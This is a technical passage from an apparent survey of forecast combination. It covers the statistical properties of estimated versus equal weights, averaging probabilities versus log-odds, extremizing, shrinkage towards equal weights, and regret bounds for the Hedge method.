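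The same comparison explains Guerre and Wang's limit on the number of groups. A group's estimate has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. If its weight depends on that error, or on the same data, the interaction produces a bias of order $1/n$. These biases needn't cancel across groups, so the average can keep a bias of order $1/n$. Its standard error, when all groups share one parameter, is of order $1/\sqrt{Gn}$. The bias divided by the standard error is therefore of order

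$$\frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{Gn}}=\sqrt{\frac Gn}.$$

For the usual confidence intervals to remain valid, $G$ must grow more slowly than $n$, or equivalently more slowly than $\sqrt N$.

This limit applies when each estimator's own bias is of order $1/n$ or smaller. If the bias is of order $n^{-b}$, with $b$ between one half and one, $G$ must grow more slowly than $n^{2b-1}$. The theory also requires $G$ to go to infinity, the estimators to be independent across groups given the true parameters, and their errors to have finite eighth moments after scaling by $\sqrt n$. If the true parameter varies between groups by an amount that doesn't shrink, the standard error is larger and $G$ can grow almost as fast as $n^2$ when $b$ is at least one. Gu and Chen had earlier reached that faster rate for a single shared parameter by computing the weights and the estimates from separate parts of the sample. This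 removes the interaction bias, but may be impossible when a study publishes only its results.

For a single parameter, Guerre and Wang propose the adaptive weights

$$\hat W_g\propto\frac{1}{\check\Sigma+\hat\Omega_g/n_g},$$

where $\hat\Omega_g/n_g$ is the estimated sampling variance in group $g$. The other term, $\check\Sigma$, estimates how much the true parameter varies between groups. It equals the variance of the group estimates minus their average sampling variance. Suppose two groups have sampling variances of 0.01 and 0.04. If $\check\Sigma=0$, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as inverse-variance weights. If $\check\Sigma=0.09$, they are about 0.57 and 0.43, because most of the variation would remain even if both groups were very large. Guerre and Wang prove that, under their growth limit, these weights are asymptotically optimal among weighted averages whether or not the groups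 share one parameter.

They tested the weights in simulations of a yes-or-no choice model, with 1,000 observations per group and up to 600 groups. When all groups shared one parameter, adaptive and inverse-variance weights reduced the root mean squared error by at least 30 per cent compared with equal weights. With 600 groups, nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the true value about 91 per cent of the time for equal weights and over 94 per cent for the other two. Equal weights are fixed and can't interact with the estimators, so their lower coverage most likely comes from the estimators' own bias. When the parameter varied across groups around a mean of 1, inverse-variance weights gave an average of about 0.94. Adding groups did not correct this error, which arose because the sampling variance depended on the parameter.

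The growth limit doesn't give the inflation forecaster a maximum number of institutions. The institutions' forecast errors share a shock, so they aren't independent, and $n$ is the number of observations behind each estimate, not the length of a forecasting record. But the same kind of interaction can occur when someone fits many forecasting models and their combining weights to the same data.

### Does estimating the weights matter in the limit?

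Wang and colleagues also report that Claeskens and colleagues disagree with Zischke and colleagues about whether estimating the weights adds bias and variance when $m$ is fixed. Zischke and colleagues find no such effect asymptotically because their result omits terms of order $1/T$. The two analyses also differ in what they measure and assume.

Claeskens and colleagues study the bias of the combined forecast, which is the covariance between the estimated weight and the gap between the forecasts. This covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so if the weight's standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, the bias shrinks at least as fast and adds at most a term of order $1/T$ to the MSE. Zischke and colleagues study the bias and variability of the combination's expected score on new data, so a small bias in the forecast hardly affects their measure.

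Their theorem also requires the forecaster to choose the weights by the same score that later measures performance. Performance is flat near the chosen weights only when the scores match, and small errors in the weights then have almost no effect. They simulated a combination of two models with between 500 and 2,000 observations. When they used the same score for both purposes, estimating the weight gave nearly the same results as fixing it at its best value. When they chose the weight for accuracy in the lower tail but measured accuracy over the whole distribution, the two sets of results differed noticeably.

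The theorem covers distributional forecasts from a fixed number of models. Zischke and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to point forecasts, but Frazier and colleagues later derived a similar result that includes them. Neither result covers the case where $m$ grows in proportion to $T$, where estimation error remains a fixed share of the MSE.

With a few models and thousands of observations, the two analyses largely agree, because both allow for a loss of accuracy from estimating the weights that disappears as $T$ grows. They still differ on what matters in practice. Zischke and colleagues argue that an analysis that ignores model estimation may have little practical relevance, because model estimation is the larger source of variability. This is a good reason to improve the models, but it is less relevant to the choice between estimated and equal weights. Both combinations use the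 same fitted models, so when equal weights are optimal, variability from model estimation affects both almost equally, and the difference between them comes from the smaller variability in the estimated weights. The inflation forecaster, who receives finished forecasts from institutions, has no models to re-estimate.

### When the best weights drift

So far, we have assumed that the best weights stay the same as $T$ grows. If an institution changes its staff or the economy changes, old outcomes provide information about weights that are no longer best. Elliott and Liao point out that a regression on the whole record then estimates an average of past optimal weights instead of the current ones.

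A simple model shows how this limits the useful length of the record. In the two-forecast example, suppose the best weight on the first forecast is now 0.677 but moves each quarter by an independent random step with standard deviation $s$. If the forecaster estimates the weight from the last $T$ outcomes, and the other quantities in the example stay constant, the combination's MSE is approximately

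$$0.871\left(1+\frac1{T-2}\right)+1.24\,s^2\,\frac{(T+1)(2T+1)}{6T}.$$

The first term, the MSE without drift, falls as $T$ grows. The second, the MSE that drift adds, rises almost in proportion to $T$ for long records.

| Outcomes used | No drift | $s=0.02$ | $s=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.992 |
| 30 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| 100 | 0.880 | 0.897 | 0.985 |
| 300 | 0.874 | 0.924 | 1.185 |

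The simple average currently has an MSE of 0.910. With the slower drift, the best record length is about 75 outcomes, and estimated weights still beat the simple average. With the faster drift, the best length is about 31 outcomes, and estimated weights don't beat the simple average at any record length.

Bates and Granger allowed for such changes in 1969. Two of their proposals, which Wang and colleagues restate for any number of forecasts, are to use only the most recent errors or to give older errors less weight. If each error counts 5 per cent more than the one before it, even an endless record is equivalent to only about 41 equally weighted outcomes. Wang and colleagues cite numerical examples in which time-varying weights substantially improved forecasts after structural changes, but warn that these methods make the weights more variable and work poorly when the series is stable. The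 forecaster usually has to use the same short record to judge how fast the best weights are drifting, and the estimated weights would vary from year to year even if the best weights did not.

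## Do the two properties carry over to combined probabilities?

Asymptotic unbiasedness and asymptotic efficiency describe how an estimator of a fixed quantity behaves as the sample grows. When several forecasters give probabilities for one event, the natural quantity to estimate is the event's "true" probability, and the natural sample size is the number of forecasters, $m$. Whether an average approaches that probability as $m$ grows depends on the scale used for averaging and on why the forecasters disagree.

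### Forecasters who differ only by noise

Suppose that every forecaster tries to report the same log-odds, $\mu$, and misses by an independent normal error:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\mu+\varepsilon_i .$$

Let $\mu=2$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.881, and let the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One can average the reported probabilities, or average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. The table shows both as estimators of 0.881.

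| Forecasters, $m$ | Bias, averaged probabilities | Bias, averaged log-odds | Root MSE, averaged probabilities | Root MSE, averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.036 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 5 | −0.036 | −0.008 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| 20 | −0.036 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| No limit | −0.036 | 0 | 0.036 | 0 |

As more forecasters join, the average of their probabilities tends to 0.845. Equal errors in log-odds have unequal effects on the probability, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability flattens as it nears 1. For example, log-odds of 1 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 0.731 and 0.953, which average 0.842, while their midpoint of 2 corresponds to 0.881.

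Averaged log-odds are exactly unbiased for $\mu$, but converting them back to a probability introduces a bias through the same curvature. To a close approximation, the bias is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(1-2p)}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{m},$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the errors. Here it equals $-0.040/m$. It shrinks faster than the typical error, which falls like $1/\sqrt m$, so the estimator is asymptotically unbiased in the strict sense. It is also the maximum-likelihood estimator when the errors are normal, and asymptotically efficient. In this example the small-sample bias does little harm, since it makes up only 2.4 per cent of the MSE with five forecasters.

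These results depend on the errors being centred on zero on the log-odds scale. Suppose instead that the true probability is 0.88, and that half of the forecasters say 0.80 and the other half 0.96. The average of probabilities then tends to 0.88, while averaged log-odds tend to 0.907. So each method is consistent under only one of the two versions of the noise model, and the reports for a single event can't show which version is right. The errors must also be independent, since neither method removes a shared error.

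Satopää and colleagues doubt the noise model itself because it assumes a true probability that each forecaster observes with independent error, as if all the forecasters applied the same procedure to the same data and made many small mistakes. They also object that the model doesn't link the forecasts to the outcome.

Disagreement between experts is not always noise around a common value. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* begins with two experts who put an event at 1 and 10 per cent, and a listener who doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that expert, the listener's probability should be 5.5 per cent, the average of the two. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 3.2 per cent.

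### Forecasters who know different things

Suppose an event has a base rate of one half. Each forecaster sees a separate clue that points the right way 70 per cent of the time, and the clues' errors are independent. A forecaster whose clue favours the event says 0.7, and the others say 0.3. All the forecasters are calibrated and use their clues correctly.

If four out of five forecasters say 0.7 and the fifth says 0.3, averaging their probabilities gives 0.62, and so does averaging their log-odds. Someone who saw all five clues would say 0.93, because the unfavourable clue cancels one favourable clue and leaves three. With very many forecasters, about 70 per cent say 0.7 if the event is going to happen, so the average settles at 0.58. If the event isn't going to happen, the average settles at 0.42, although in either case the clues together leave almost no doubt.

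The loss is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. It is the MSE of a probability forecast, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score, five forecasters | Brier score, no limit on forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster alone | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Averaged log-odds | 0.182 | 0.173 |
| All clues combined by Bayes' rule | 0.121 | 0 |

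The scale hardly matters here. Both averages are underconfident, meaning that they stay too close to the base rate.

Satopää traces the general result for binary events to Dawid and colleagues, who showed in 1995 that a weighted average of two calibrated forecasts is inefficient unless one forecaster knows everything the other knows. Hora in 2004 and Ranjan and Gneiting in 2010 extended it to more forecasters. The argument needs only a little algebra. For a single calibrated forecast $X$ of an outcome $Y$, the MSE is $E(Y^2)-E(X^2)$. For an average $X_w$ of calibrated forecasts, with fixed non-negative weights that sum to one, it is

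$$E(Y-X_w)^2=E(Y^2)-E(X_w^2)-\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jE(X_i-X_j)^2 .$$

The last term measures disagreement, and it is positive if any forecasters with positive weights ever differ. The average therefore has a lower MSE than any calibrated forecast with the same mean and variance, so it can't be calibrated. In the example with five forecasters, such a forecast would have an MSE of 0.237, while the average has an MSE of 0.183. The average is right more often than its probabilities imply. Its errors still average zero, so it is unbiased in the weaker sense.

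Satopää argues that the common explanation for the inefficiency, that averaging counts shared information too many times, is not quite accurate. In his example, the outcome is a number that averages zero, and two experts share one piece of information and each have one private piece. Each expert's forecast is the sum of that expert's two pieces, and the ideal forecast would add all three. The simple average gives the shared piece its full weight of 1 but each private piece a weight of only one half. If the three pieces are independent and equally informative, the best linear combination multiplies each forecast by two thirds, which gives each private piece a weight of two thirds and the shared piece a weight of four thirds. Over-counting the shared piece improves the combined forecast because the combiner can't separate it from the private pieces, which need more weight. The best weights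 on the forecasts sum to more than one, so the usual restriction that they sum to one rules them out.

### Why no ordinary average is efficient

The result about fixed weights doesn't cover the median or trimmed means, whose weights depend on the forecasts. Satopää covers most of these with a theorem about "strict means". A strict mean equals the forecasts when they all agree and lies strictly between the lowest and the highest when they don't. Trimmed means qualify, as do averages of log-odds with positive weights. The median usually qualifies too, but it doesn't if, for example, three forecasters can give only two different values, because their median is then always the lowest or the highest forecast.

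The theorem assumes that every forecast is calibrated, that each forecaster can distinguish only finitely many situations, and that at least two forecasts differ with positive probability. Under these conditions, no strict mean is efficient, which means that every strict mean sometimes differs from the expected outcome given all the forecasts.

The argument starts with the situations in which this efficient forecast takes its highest possible value, $H$. Each forecaster's forecast is an average of efficient forecasts over the situations they can't tell apart, so nobody's forecast exceeds $H$. If the forecasters disagree in one of these situations, a strict mean lies below the highest of their forecasts and therefore below $H$. If they all forecast $H$, each must know that the efficient forecast is $H$. One can set those situations aside and repeat the argument with the next-highest value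 until reaching a disagreement.

Both restrictions matter. Suppose two people forecast whether a fair die will show an even number. The first knows only whether it shows a 1, and the second knows only whether it shows a 6. When it shows a 1, the first says 0 and the second says 0.4. The efficient forecast is 0. A strict mean can't give 0 because it must lie between the two forecasts, but an aggregator that may equal the lowest forecast can.

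The finiteness condition guarantees that a highest value exists. Satopää constructs a counterexample with infinitely many distinguishable situations, in which the efficient forecast always lies strictly between the two individual forecasts. This efficient forecast is an average that gives two thirds of the weight to the forecast nearer to 0 or 1. Satopää considers such cases irrelevant in practice because neither people nor computers can hold infinite information.

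The theorem doesn't limit how much accuracy a strict mean loses. If forecasters share nearly all their information, the loss can be tiny. Satopää suggests this is why averaging worked so well in Galton's ox-weighing competition, where everyone looked at the same animal.

The theorem also has a large-sample version. Suppose each forecast is a calibrated forecast plus independent error with mean zero. Satopää calls an aggregator asymptotically efficient if, as the number of forecasters grows, it converges to the expected outcome given all the information that the forecasters might hold. This differs from the asymptotic efficiency of an estimator. The simple average removes the errors but converges to the average of the calibrated forecasts, so it is asymptotically inefficient if forecasters differ in what they know.

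Real forecasters probably disagree both because they have different information and because they make errors. According to Satopää and colleagues, who studied geopolitical forecasting tournaments, simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian aggregators also reduce bias and extract more information. But Satopää warns that a method treating all disagreement as information will overfit to the errors.

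### The logit aggregator and its single parameter

A common remedy for underconfidence is to extremize, which means moving the combined probability toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The usual way is to multiply the averaged log-odds by a factor $a$ greater than one. In the example with separate clues, the right factor is the number of forecasters, because Bayes' rule adds their log-odds instead of averaging them. If all the forecasters have identical information and make no errors, the right factor is one. In the pure noise model, the right factor tends to one as forecasters are added, and a fixed factor of 1.5 would make the combined probability converge to 0.953 instead of 0.881.

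Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, estimate the factor from past outcomes. In their model, each expert's log-odds are a compressed version of the true log-odds, plus independent normal error:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\frac{\mu}{a}+\varepsilon_i .$$

If $a$ is greater than one, the experts' probabilities are systematically too close to 0.5. For a known $a$, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\mu$ is $a\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average of the experts' log-odds. The aggregator converts $a\bar y$ back to a probability.

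The forecasts alone can't reveal $a$, since doubling both $\mu$ and $a$ leaves them unchanged. Past outcomes can. Let $\bar y_t$ be the averaged log-odds on past question $t$, let $z_t$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and let $q_t(a)=1/(1+e^{-a\bar y_t})$ be the aggregated probability. The estimate $\hat a$ maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[z_t\log q_t(a)+(1-z_t)\log(1-q_t(a))\right].$$

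This is a logistic regression of the outcomes on the averaged log-odds, without a constant. Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested the aggregator on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts and found it more accurate than several widely used methods. They also argue that having a single parameter protects it against overfitting.

If the model is right and questions are independent, then by standard theory $\hat a$ is consistent, asymptotically unbiased in the strict sense and asymptotically efficient. But these properties depend on the number of resolved questions, $T$, growing, and the data set contains 69 outcomes for estimating $a$, not 1,300.

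In a simplified case, suppose the averaged log-odds are always 1 or −1 and the true factor is 2, so the average is on the right side for 88 per cent of questions. The estimate $\hat a$ is then the log-odds of the share of past questions on which the average was on the right side. With 18 right out of 20, it is 2.2. With 20 out of 20, which happens about 8 per cent of the time, it is infinite, and the aggregator will assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the next event. Since a perfect record is possible at any $T$, $\hat a$ has no finite expected value at any sample size, like the earlier estimate of a star's distance.

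With 69 questions, a perfect record is very unlikely in this case. Excluding perfect records, $\hat a$ is about 0.06 too high on average and has a standard error of about 0.37. On a new question with averaged log-odds of 1, estimates one standard error below and above the true factor give probabilities of 0.84 and 0.91, while the correct probability is 0.88. Asking more people about the new question doesn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the past record.

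Even with unlimited past questions, an efficient estimate of $a$ doesn't guarantee an efficient aggregator. In the example with separate clues, the fitted factor approaches 5 if every past question had five forecasters, and the aggregator then uses all their information. The same factor is ten times too small for a question with fifty forecasters. When past questions vary in how much information the forecasters share, $\hat a$ approaches an intermediate value that may fit few of those questions.

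The correction also depends on the choice of model. The blog post *Extremizing with the logistic model* derives a similar rule from the assumption that experts' log-odds are, on average, a fixed fraction of what the available information supports. According to the post, an additive bias wouldn't lead to extremizing. If forecasters overstate every event's log-odds by the same amount, for example, the correction is to subtract that amount.

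### Results on Metaculus

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The table shows the versions that give more weight to recent forecasts. The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Lower is better for both scores.

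| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Averaged log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average of probabilities, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Averaged log-odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman–Roughgarden factor, starting from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman–Roughgarden factor, starting from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

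Averaged log-odds beat averaged probabilities, but extremizing both reduces the gap in log score from 0.022 to 0.005. This suggests that averaging log-odds did better on these questions largely because it gives more extreme answers, not because errors are centred on the log-odds scale. Weighting by recency mattered more than the choice of scale. Without it, averaged probabilities had a log score of 0.439 and averaged log-odds 0.410, both worse than the recency-weighted average of probabilities.

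Sevilla chose the factors of 1.55 and 1.60 to minimise the log score on the same 899 questions. A factor fitted this way can't do worse on those questions than not extremizing, so part of its advantage may be overfitting. The factor in the last two rows avoids this problem because it depends only on the number of forecasters, approaching $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73) in large groups. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived it from a worst-case guarantee, and it did almost as well as a fitted factor. But their theory concerns estimates of numerical quantities, and it was Sevilla who applied it to log-odds.

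Neyman and Roughgarden's method moves the average away from a baseline, which need not be 50 per cent and can matter as much as the factor. Only 36 per cent of these Metaculus questions resolved positively. If the averaged log-odds correspond to a probability of 45 per cent, a factor of 1.73 lowers it to 41 per cent with a baseline of 50 per cent, but raises it to 52 per cent with a baseline of 36 per cent. The 36 per cent baseline gave the best scores in the table, but Sevilla calculated it from the outcomes of the questions being forecast. A forecaster working in real time would have to use the rate so far, and Sevilla found only weak evidence that this rate is stable.

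A factor that suited past questions may also be wrong for future ones. It becomes too large if forecasters learn that they have been underconfident and correct for it, or if they see one another's estimates and so come to share more information. Suppose a community's combined forecasts have become calibrated and give an event a probability of 0.8. Extremizing by 1.55 turns this into 0.90 and worsens the expected log score from 0.500 to 0.540. If the forecasts had still been underconfident and the true probability were 0.90, extremizing would have improved the expected score by 0.033. The benefit depends on whether the underconfidence persists, which a good fit to past questions can't establish. In a comment on Sevilla's draft, Neyman also argued that the factor should ultimately come from data rather than from the theory.

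### Learned weights for language models

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested learned weights on probability forecasts by 70 language models. Across 1,121 pairs of weaker models, averages with learned weights matched or beat the most accurate single model in the pair's comparison group 28.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.2 per cent for simple averages. When the forecasts were combined on the log-odds scale, the rates were 7.5 and 4.6 per cent. The weights didn't have to sum to one, so they could correct the overall level of the forecasts as well as favour the better model. Peng and colleagues used test scores to choose both the strongest model and the eligible pairs, but they compared learned and equal weights on the same pairs and against the same benchmark. They also had far more data than most forecasters have, with roughly 500 to 1,500 training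 outcomes for estimating two coefficients. Some outcomes came from related parts of the same question, which the random split could divide between the training and test data. This may have inflated the success rate of the learned weights.

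## What works better in small samples, and can anything be guaranteed?

In the two-forecast example with twenty past outcomes, the estimated weight on the first forecast is right on average but varies a lot, while the equal weight is fixed but too low. A weight halfway between them is also biased, but it gives a lower MSE than either.

*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) works through the same trade-off for estimates of treatment effects. Suppose an unbiased estimator has variance $V$, and a second, independent estimator has an MSE of $M$, which includes its squared bias. Giving the second estimator a weight of $\lambda$ produces an MSE of

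$$(1-\lambda)^2V+\lambda^2M,$$

which is lowest at $\lambda=V/(V+M)$. The minimum is $VM/(V+M)$, which is always below $V$. However biased the second estimator is, a small enough $\lambda$ helps, because the saving in variance is roughly proportional to $\lambda$ and the cost is proportional to $\lambda^2$. The difficulty is that the best $\lambda$ depends on the bias, which is usually unknown.

### The James–Stein result

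Charles Stein proved in 1956 that shrinkage can help without any knowledge of the bias, provided that one estimates at least three quantities at once. Let $X_1,\dots,X_k$ be independent normal observations with unknown means $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ and a known variance $\sigma^2$. The obvious estimate of each $\theta_i$ is $X_i$, and the total MSE is then $k\sigma^2$. The estimator that Willard James and Stein published in 1961 is

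$$\hat\theta_i=\left(1-\frac{(k-2)\sigma^2}{S}\right)X_i,\qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^kX_j^2 .$$

It pulls every observation towards zero by the same proportion, and pulls harder when the observations are small relative to the noise. To see why it works, replace $k-2$ in the formula with any constant $c$. For $k\geq3$, integration by parts gives the total MSE as

$$k\sigma^2-\left[2c(k-2)-c^2\right]\sigma^4\,E(1/S).$$

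The bracket is largest at $c=k-2$, where it equals $(k-2)^2$. The total MSE is therefore below $k\sigma^2$ whatever the true means are. One estimator *dominates* another if its MSE is never higher, whatever the true values, and is lower for some of them. With one or two means, $E(1/S)$ is infinite, so the argument fails. In those cases no estimator dominates the observations themselves.

With five means and a variance of 1, the plain observations have a total MSE of 5. The James–Stein estimator has a total MSE of 2 if all five true means are 0, about 3.7 if they are all 1, and about 4.8 if they are all 3. Unlike Hodges' estimator, it reduces the total MSE near its target without increasing it elsewhere. But the estimate of one unusual mean can still get worse, because the result applies to the total.

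The same result holds for shrinkage towards any point chosen in advance, not only zero. Wang and colleagues report Hendry and Clements's suggestion that combining forecasts is itself an application of James–Stein estimation. The analogy is loose, because the theorem concerns several different quantities, whereas the forecasts in a combination all have the same target. The theorem applies more directly to the combination weights.

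### Shrinking weights towards 1/m

Diebold and Pauly (1990), in *The use of prior information in forecast combination*, used Bayesian methods to pull estimated weights towards equality without making them exactly equal. In the simplest version of this idea, each weight becomes

$$w_i(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\hat w_i+\frac{\lambda}{m}.$$

A shrinkage factor of $\lambda=0$ gives the least-squares weights and $\lambda=1$ gives the simple average. The table shows the MSE of the combined forecast in the two-forecast example, with normal errors that are independent over time.

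| Shrinkage factor, $\lambda$ | $T=10$ | $T=20$ | $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (estimated weights) | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.880 |
| 0.25 | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.878 |
| 0.5 | 0.908 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| 1 (simple average) | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.910 |

The best factor is about 0.74 with ten outcomes, 0.55 with twenty and 0.19 with a hundred. Being somewhat wrong about it does little harm. With twenty outcomes, any of the three intermediate values in the table beats both extremes.

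Large-sample theory is almost no help in choosing $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.5 as the record grows, the weights converge to the wrong values. If $\lambda=c/T$ for some constant $c$, the shrunken weights have the same limiting distribution as the least-squares weights, so they are just as efficient asymptotically. This is true for every $c$, but with twenty outcomes, $c=5$ gives $\lambda=0.25$ and $c=15$ gives $\lambda=0.75$.

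The forecaster therefore has to choose $\lambda$ by judgement or from the data. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) takes the second approach, with a data-driven factor between 0 and 1. The James–Stein argument leads to another such factor when there are at least four forecasts, because a regression whose weights sum to one then has at least three free weights. Let $Q$ be the sum of squared errors on the record for the fitted weights and $Q_0$ the sum for the simple average. The factor is

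$$\hat\lambda=\frac{m-3}{T-m+3}\cdot\frac{Q}{Q_0-Q},$$

with a cap at 1. Suppose the simple average of the five institutions' forecasts had an average squared error of 1.00 over the twenty outcomes, and the fitted weights reduced it to 0.75. Then $\hat\lambda$ is one third, and a fitted weight of 0.50 becomes 0.40. If the fitted weights had reduced the error only to 0.90, $\hat\lambda$ would be 1 and the result would be the simple average. A reduction to 0.80 is about what one would expect if equal weights were optimal, and it gives a factor of 0.44.

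If the errors are normal and independent over time, these shrunken weights dominate the least-squares weights at any $T\geq m$ in expected squared error, averaged over the past patterns of disagreement between the forecasts. The result doesn't guarantee that they beat the simple average, and they won't if equal weights are optimal.

### Biased weights and biased forecasts

An equal weight is a biased estimate of the optimal weight unless the two are the same. But the simple average of unbiased forecasts is still unbiased, because its weights are fixed in advance and sum to one. Shrinking the weights towards $1/m$ also adds bias to the weights but not to the forecast.

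Moving the weights toward equality can even reduce bias. In the eagle-count example, inverse-variance weights made the combination 0.5 too low on average. Moving them halfway to equality halves their covariance with the counts, so the combination is only 0.25 too low on average.

Many regression methods, however, shrink coefficients towards zero instead, and the weights then usually sum to less than one. If the regression has no constant, this can bias a combination of unbiased forecasts, as in version A of the Granger–Ramanathan regressions. Elliott and Liao raise a similar objection to a method that makes the squared weights sum to one, because the weights themselves then generally don't sum to one.

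### Averaging a subset

Elliott and Liao also propose a method based on their worst case for the simple average, in which the optimal combination averages the independent forecasters and ignores the near-duplicates. The method doesn't compute any weights by regression.

The procedure is to list every subset of three or more forecasts, average the forecasts in each, and keep the average with the lowest MSE on the record. The full set is on the list, so the method can choose the simple average. With five institutions there are 16 candidates, and with ten there are 968. (Elliott and Liao's simulations must have allowed pairs as well, since with three forecasts their method gives different results from the simple average.)

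Subset averaging still involves estimation error, because a subset may have the lowest past MSE by luck. But each weight is either 0 or 1/k, where k is the size of the subset, which rules out weights such as 30 and −29. Elliott and Liao expect this restriction to reduce the estimation error. Subset averaging is also a form of model selection, so a small change in the past data can change the chosen subset and make the combined forecast jump.

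### Using the current forecasts as well as the record

The weights so far depend only on past errors. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, also reduce the weight of forecasts that are far from the others on the present occasion. Let $d_i$ be the distance of forecast $i$ from the centre of the group, and let $s_i$ be a prior weight based on that forecaster's record. In one version, the weights minimise

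$$\sum_i w_i^2d_i^2+\lambda\sum_i(w_i-s_i)^2,$$

subject to being non-negative and summing to one. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights closer to the prior weights. Other versions take the logarithm of the first sum, or replace the second with an entropy penalty, $\sum_i s_i\log(1/w_i)$, which grows without limit as the weight of any forecaster with a positive prior weight approaches zero.

Suppose the five institutions forecast inflation of 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 and 4.0 per cent, with a mean of 2.4. If the prior weights are equal and $\lambda=1$, the highest forecast gets a weight of 0.08 and the combined forecast is 2.16. If that institution instead has a prior weight of 0.6 because of its record, and the others have 0.1 each, its final weight rises to 0.21 and the combined forecast becomes 2.42.

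The derivation of the first sum is weaker than the idea behind it. Su and colleagues assume that the forecasts are independent draws from one distribution. Every forecast then has the same variance, so equal weights would minimise the combination's variance. The method produces unequal weights because it replaces the common variance with each forecast's squared distance from the centre, an estimate based on a single observation. Weights that depend on the current forecasts can also bias the combination. If forecasters are right on average but occasionally far too high, reducing the weight of outliers makes the combination too low.

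Su and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\lambda$, the method's MSE approaches the variance of the outcome at the rate $1/m$ as the number of forecasters $m$ grows, the same rate as for the simple average. This is another large-sample result, and it doesn't show how the method compares with the simple average when there are five forecasters, because excess errors of $1/m$ and $100/m$ both satisfy it.

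### A guarantee for every single outcome

For the simple average, there is a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the forecasters or the outcome. Let $\bar f$ be the average of the forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_m$, and write each error as $y-f_i=(y-\bar f)+(\bar f-f_i)$. When we square this and average over the forecasters, the cross term disappears because the deviations from $\bar f$ sum to zero. Rearranging gives

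$$(y-\bar f)^2=\frac1m\sum_i(y-f_i)^2-\frac1m\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

The last term can't be negative, so the simple average's squared error never exceeds the forecasters' average squared error. The difference equals the variance of the forecasts around their mean. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* uses a similar decomposition into accuracy and diversity to set its shrinkage factor.

The benchmark is the average result of picking a forecaster at random, which is not very demanding. Suppose inflation is 2.0 per cent and the forecasts were 2.1, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.4. Their average is 3.4, with a squared error of 1.96, compared with an average of 2.60 for the individual forecasts. But the best forecast has a squared error of only 0.01. The simple average can also be less accurate than a single forecaster over a long period. In the earlier example with error variances of 1, 3 and 5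 and correlations of 0.9, its MSE was 2.57, which is below the forecasters' average of 3 but far above the best forecaster's 1.

The inequality also holds for any convex loss, and for any non-negative weights that sum to one if the benchmark uses the same weights. It therefore covers averaged probabilities under both the Brier score and the log score, but not averaged log-odds under the Brier score. For example, if two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 and it happens, their average Brier score is 0.615. Averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 0.09 and a worse score of 0.826.

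### Guarantees against the best forecaster

A more demanding benchmark is the forecaster who ends up with the best record. Nobody knows in advance who that will be, so a method has to learn it and incurs extra loss in doing so. A family of methods called Hedge starts with equal weights and, after each outcome, multiplies every forecaster's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that forecaster's loss and $\eta$ is a learning rate. It then rescales the weights to sum to one.

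The difference between the method's total loss and that of the best forecaster is called regret. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, review the standard bound. If every loss is between 0 and 1 and $\eta=\sqrt{8\log m/T}$, then after $T$ outcomes the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\log m}.$$

The outcomes needn't be random, and the bound holds even if an opponent chooses them to make the method look bad.

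For squared error, when forecasts and outcomes are all between 0 and 1, a learning rate of $\tfrac12$ gives a better bound with a short proof. With that rate, $e^{-\eta(y-f)^2}$ is a concave function of the forecast $f$. Its value at the combined forecast is therefore at least the weighted average of its values at the individual forecasts. Multiplying these inequalities over all $T$ outcomes gives

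$$e^{-\eta L}\;\geq\;\frac1m\sum_ie^{-\eta L_i}\;\geq\;\frac1me^{-\eta L_{\min}},$$

where $L$ is the combination's total loss, $L_i$ is forecaster $i$'s and $L_{\min}$ is the lowest of these. Taking logarithms shows that the regret is at most $(\log m)/\eta=2\log m$, however long the record.

| Outcomes, $T$ | General bound per outcome, $m=5$ | Squared-error bound per outcome, $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|
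| 20 | 0.201 | 0.161 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.003 |

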